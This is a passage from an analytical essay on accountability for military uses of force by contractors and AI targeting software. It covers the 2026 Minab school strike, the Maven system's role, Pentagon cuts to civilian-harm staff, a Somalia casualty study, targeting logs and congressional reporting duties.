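It is hard to tell whether the new monitoring made guards more careful. Officials reported fewer shootings by contractors in 2008, but violence across Iraq fell steeply that year, so the guards also met fewer threats. The order covered all of Blackwater's convoys at once, which left no unmonitored convoys for comparison. The database more clearly fell short, since Congress's auditors repeatedly found its entries incomplete and agencies kept counting their contractors by survey.

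### Discipline without a guilty mind

An agent in a convoy can report a guard who broke the rules even if no prosecutor could prove a crime. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, uses the term "administrative accountability" for internal inquiries, discipline and reforms. It suits autonomous weapons because it doesn't require proof of intent, which prosecutors will usually lack. A commander can remove a careless officer after an inquiry, which can also lead to new training or a change in the software.

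The American military has disciplined its own members after attacks that were not prosecuted. In October 2015 an American gunship crew looking for a different building attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Military investigators concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had knowingly attacked a hospital. The military still disciplined 16 people, and within seven months it published about 3,000 pages of its investigation, with parts blacked out. Médecins Sans Frontières, the charity that ran the hospital, objected that the military had investigated itself and asked for an independent inquiry.

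That objection is serious because, as Dickinson accepts, this kind of accountability depends on officials willing to pursue it. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the strike until journalists showed that the driver it had targeted worked for an aid group. It then admitted the mistake but disciplined nobody.

Dickinson answers that a bureaucracy contains people with different aims. If a ministry sets up procedures for investigating civilian harm, it has to hire specialists to run them, who may come to defend the rules from within. The Pentagon did this in 2023, when it opened its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The war with Iran showed how easily later leaders can undo such work.

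### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They were almost certainly American Tomahawks. The school had just announced that it was closing because of the war, and parents were on their way to collect their children. Airwars (2026) quotes a Red Crescent doctor who said that staff moved pupils to the prayer room after the first missile, and that the second hit that part of the building.

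Published death tolls range from about 150 to just over 180. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, and a letter from Democratic senators (U.S. Senate, 2026) cited at least 175 people. The early figures were probably too high, because rescuers could not at first identify about 40 per cent of the bodies. In April, after DNA tests, the local prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. By October Airwars had the names of 157 dead, including 123 children no older than 13. These two counts are the most reliable because they rest on named people. They are not independent, however, because Airwars checked many of its names against the prosecutor's list.

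The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's military. Walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. American databases still listed the site as military.

An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report, explains that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the record.

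The people approving targets did receive another warning, three unnamed sources told CNN. The Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts that intelligence on sites in Iran was years out of date, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders went ahead for "expediency", because they needed many targets quickly for the start of the war.

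The two failures need different remedies. Linking the analyst's tool to the target database would have shown planners the 2019 note, but it would not have stopped commanders from using a record they could see was old. To prevent that, someone needs the authority to hold up a target until an analyst has checked it.

### The people who might have checked

The Pentagon had been dismissing the staff most likely to insist on such a check. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine at the end of the year, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026), which cites an unreleased Pentagon report. The center also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead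 Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command, which ran the war with Iran, cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one.

No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike, officials told Bloomberg. Nobody can know whether the old team would have caught the mistake, but it seems to have had a chance. Ten people working one 40-hour week could have spent about 24 minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 or so targets, while one person would have had less than two and a half minutes for each. Anyone who looked could have found the school quickly, since it appeared in Iranian business listings.

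Congress had required the Pentagon to have such a center, and the Pentagon kept it open with nine people. Wes Bryant, who led its assessments until the department pushed him out, told Turse that officials had kept "a thread of the program" mostly so they could say they were following the law. The remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

### Was it the software or the people?

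Within days of the strike, critics blamed AI, because the military was using Maven and Claude in the same campaign. The New York Times (2026), citing officials, reported in March that the strike probably reflected a common human error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers and people familiar with the campaign, who said that the compound had probably been on a list that analysts had built up over decades. Software that compared old and new satellite images, or searched the internet, might have prevented the strike.

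In September Bloomberg published a longer investigation, based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary in a partisan newsletter, overstates the findings in its headline, because the officials listed overreliance on AI alongside old intelligence and staff cuts. Planners had used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours, and some of them expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do for Minab.

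This seems to conflict with CNN's account of alerts that commanders ignored. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in another program, or if they warned only that a record was old, not that newer images contradicted it. A planner who saw hundreds of identical warnings about old records might well assume that Maven would pick out the serious ones.

The evidence so far suggests that AI did not put the school on the target list. But AI may have made the strike more likely by shortening the time people spent on each target and giving them misplaced confidence that a machine was checking.

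Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. After the strike, the company, Central Command and the Pentagon's Maven office made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven still cannot correct the official database, so the next planner may start from the same wrong record.

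The changes do not prove that Palantir was careless. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. But a repair can help show that a precaution was feasible, and international humanitarian law requires militaries to take feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence was itself a failure to take them. That argument is persuasive, especially if commanders had seen the warnings, and it holds whether or not Maven worked properly.

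### An investigation without a published finding

Almost everything known about the causes comes from anonymous sources. In March, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) cited one official for the preliminary finding that the United States was at fault. The claim that alerts were ignored comes from CNN's three sources. The claims about the 2019 note and the reliance on Maven come from officials' descriptions of a report that the public has not seen.

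The official record is much thinner. In March Hegseth announced an investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, WFMD reported. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told lawmakers that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Cooper has also testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. ProPublica notes that President Trump said on 7 March, without giving evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused it, but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

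The investigating general submitted a first version of the report in April, according to lawmakers, and Central Command has kept it since. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages, and that analysts finished the first two within a week. By early July, nobody had ordered the third, a full review of the intelligence, usually by the Defense Intelligence Agency. One source linked this to the agency's review of the 2025 American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, which contradicted the president's claims of success. Hegseth later dismissed the agency's director.

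Another official gave Cohen a more innocent explanation. The official said the general's investigation was supposed to replace the third stage and was taking longer because the mistakes went back years and involved many people. Both accounts may be partly right, but the Pentagon can say whose missile it was even while a complicated inquiry continues. The military published its Kunduz investigation in under seven months, but it had released no findings nine months after Minab.

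Dickinson's condition has therefore failed in the most important case so far. The institution's investigators seem to have done serious work, but leaders who did not want to publish the result could withhold it.

### Counting the dead in Somalia

Outsiders can sometimes count deaths even when they cannot get records. In November 2026 Shabibi published a study of an earlier use of Maven. According to the journalist Katrina Manson, the military had introduced Maven's image-recognition software at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars had already logged every alleged American strike in Somalia since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before the software arrived with the two years after.

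| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The figures appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier average, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians (153 × 25/64), roughly 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from a rise in the average number of civilians killed per strike, from 0.39 to 0.52.

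Even the rise from one strike in seven (about nine of the first 64) to one in five (about 31 of the next 153) is weak evidence. With so few strikes, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Commanders no longer needed near certainty that they would harm no civilians, and more junior officers could approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the toll without AI. A sound test would compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules, but the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it.

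The study weakens the claim that AI had already made American strikes safer for civilians. If Maven had greatly improved accuracy, one would expect fewer deaths per strike, unless the looser rules cancelled out the gain. There is also reason to doubt that accuracy improved so much. According to Manson's book, the first Maven models detected objects correctly less than 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 per cent, although these figures are not specific to Somalia.

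Official figures would not have been an adequate substitute for Airwars's count. The Intercept (2020) reported that, as late as 2020, the military command for Africa maintained that more than a decade of strikes and raids had harmed only two Somali civilians. Airwars relies on local news, social media and relatives, so it can miss deaths in places that reporters cannot reach, and some of its sources may be wrong or partisan. But its count is so much higher than two that only enormous errors could explain the difference.

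### What a log can show

The use of AI in a strike can stay hidden for years. In October 2019 American forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home, but the military rejected his claim. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's part became public only this year, through Manson's book.

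A log would have recorded the detection immediately. Targeting software can automatically store which data it used, what appeared on the screen, who approved the target and when. This record doesn't depend on witnesses, who may forget, panic or agree on a story with their colleagues. Like footage from a convoy, it also avoids the legal problems that compelled statements create.

After the Vincennes shot down an airliner, several of the crew told investigators that the plane had been descending towards the ship, but the combat system's tapes showed that it had been climbing. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted what the crew perceived, so the crew were probably not lying. Without the tapes, their account might have become the accepted one. The Navy published a censored version of the investigation about seven weeks after the shooting, but punished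 nobody.

A good log could settle much of the argument over whether AI or people were to blame for Minab. It would show whether Maven proposed the school or only displayed a site that planners had already chosen. It would also show whether an age warning appeared, who dismissed it, and how long each reviewer had the target open.

A log would not show what the reviewers were thinking, since an officer may stare at a warning for a minute without taking it in, or recognise a bad target in two seconds. It also would not show why a neural network gave a building a high score, or why nobody searched for the school online. Investigators would still need interviews, but they could check the answers against the log.

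The larger problem is that the military controls the logs and can classify them. The Nisour Square trial depended partly on Iraqis who had been in the square and could describe what they saw, but a targeting decision on a computer has no bystanders. The supplier may also see very little, as Anthropic found with Claude. Cohen's sources said that Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to read even the interviews with those involved in the Minab strike, although other commanders could have learned from these interviews while they were still bombing Iran.

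A government could reduce this dependence by sending a copy of every log to an inspector general outside the chain of command. After a credible report of civilian deaths, the relevant files would automatically be locked against changes or deletion. The inspector could keep them secret and still tell Congress whether the official account matched them. Existing technology is enough for this, but the defence ministry would have to be willing to create evidence against itself, or the legislature would have to make it do so.

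### Wars that voters barely notice

Legislatures usually act when voters care, and voters have more reason to care about a war when people they know are dying in it. Critics of both contractors and autonomous weapons argue that delegating force removes this pressure on legislatures.

Contractors' deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan were easy to overlook. The Pentagon announced the name of each dead soldier, but the main public figures on contractor deaths came from insurance claims, which relied on employers filing them. Steven Schooner and Collin Swan used those claims to show that more contractors than soldiers died in the first half of 2010. Brown University's Costs of War project later estimated that about 8,000 American-hired contractors had died in the wars after September 2001, compared with about 7,000 troops. Many of those contractors were foreigners whose deaths no American newspaper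 mentioned.

The public seems to care about contractors' deaths when it hears of them. In an experiment that Deborah Avant and Lee Sigelman published in 2010, Americans who read about dead contractors reacted much like those who read about dead soldiers. Using contractors may therefore reduce political opposition to a war mainly because their deaths go unreported, which better counting could correct.

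It could not do the same for machines, because nobody dies when a drone is lost. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, found in survey experiments published in 2016 that Americans were much more willing to use autonomous weapons when doing so would protect American troops. Experiments by James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke likewise found more support for attacks by drones than for attacks by ground forces. These studies measure answers to short imaginary scenarios. In a real war, people also hear about costs, setbacks and dead civilians, so the effect outside a survey may be smaller.

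The clearest real case is the bombing of Libya in 2011. Barack Obama continued it beyond the 60 days that the War Powers Resolution allows for "hostilities" without Congress's approval. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate that the operation did not amount to hostilities, partly because American troops faced little risk. By then, allies were carrying out most of the strikes, and the United States was using armed drones for some of its own. Lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department had reportedly disagreed with Koh's interpretation.

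If that argument is right, a president who sends only machines may never need Congress's approval, however many people the machines kill. The law would protect American soldiers from an unauthorised war but not the people on the other side. Koh's argument did not prevent Congress from acting, though. In June 2011 the House refused to authorise the operation and, on the same day, rejected a bill to restrict its funding. The low risk to Americans made it easy for members to avoid a decision, but members also had political reasons for avoiding one. Low risk can also be beneficial. Obama's stated aim was to protect Libyans from a massacre, and he might not have acted if that had meant risking American lives.

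When a war kills few of a country's own people, the civilians it kills become the main loss of life that voters might hear about. That makes the Pentagon's staff cuts more serious, because the dismissed staff were the ones who counted and explained those deaths.

### What Congress has to be told

American law requires the Pentagon to give Congress some information about autonomous weapons. Under the defence act for 2024, the Pentagon must tell the armed services and appropriations committees within 30 days if it changes its directive on these weapons. The act for 2025 requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and fielded. The act for 2026 also requires notice if the Pentagon waives the review that senior officials carry out. The committees should therefore learn of a looser directive soon after the Pentagon adopts one, even if the public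 does not.

All three duties use the directive's definitions, so, like the directive, they don't cover Maven. A duty that applied to targeting software would be more useful, especially if it required the Pentagon to report how many targets the software proposed, how long people took to review them and how many turned out to be civilian.

Lawmakers can also ask questions, as they did after the Minab strike. The Associated Press reported that more than 45 senators wrote to Hegseth in March about responsibility for the strike and the cuts to civilian-protection staff. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to him about the role of AI in choosing targets. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that lawmakers demanded the findings again in July. The Pentagon could ignore these letters because they had no legal force.

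A congressional committee normally needs the majority party's support to issue a subpoena. In 2007 the president's opponents controlled the House, so a committee could obtain Blackwater's incident reports and question its founder, Erik Prince, in public two weeks after Nisour Square. In the months after Minab, the president's own party controlled both chambers. Republican members also have reasons to want accurate targeting, but an inquiry would embarrass a president most of them support.

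A standing duty to report applies even when no majority wants an inquiry. Congress requires the Pentagon to account for the civilians its operations kill. Under that requirement, the Pentagon admitted in August 2026 that two American strikes in Yemen the previous year had killed more than 140 civilians (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). The report came out only after a leak, but the toll was among the largest that the United States has officially accepted in recent times. If the requirement stays in force, the report on 2026 will have to give the date, place and number of dead for Minab, but not the software the planners used.
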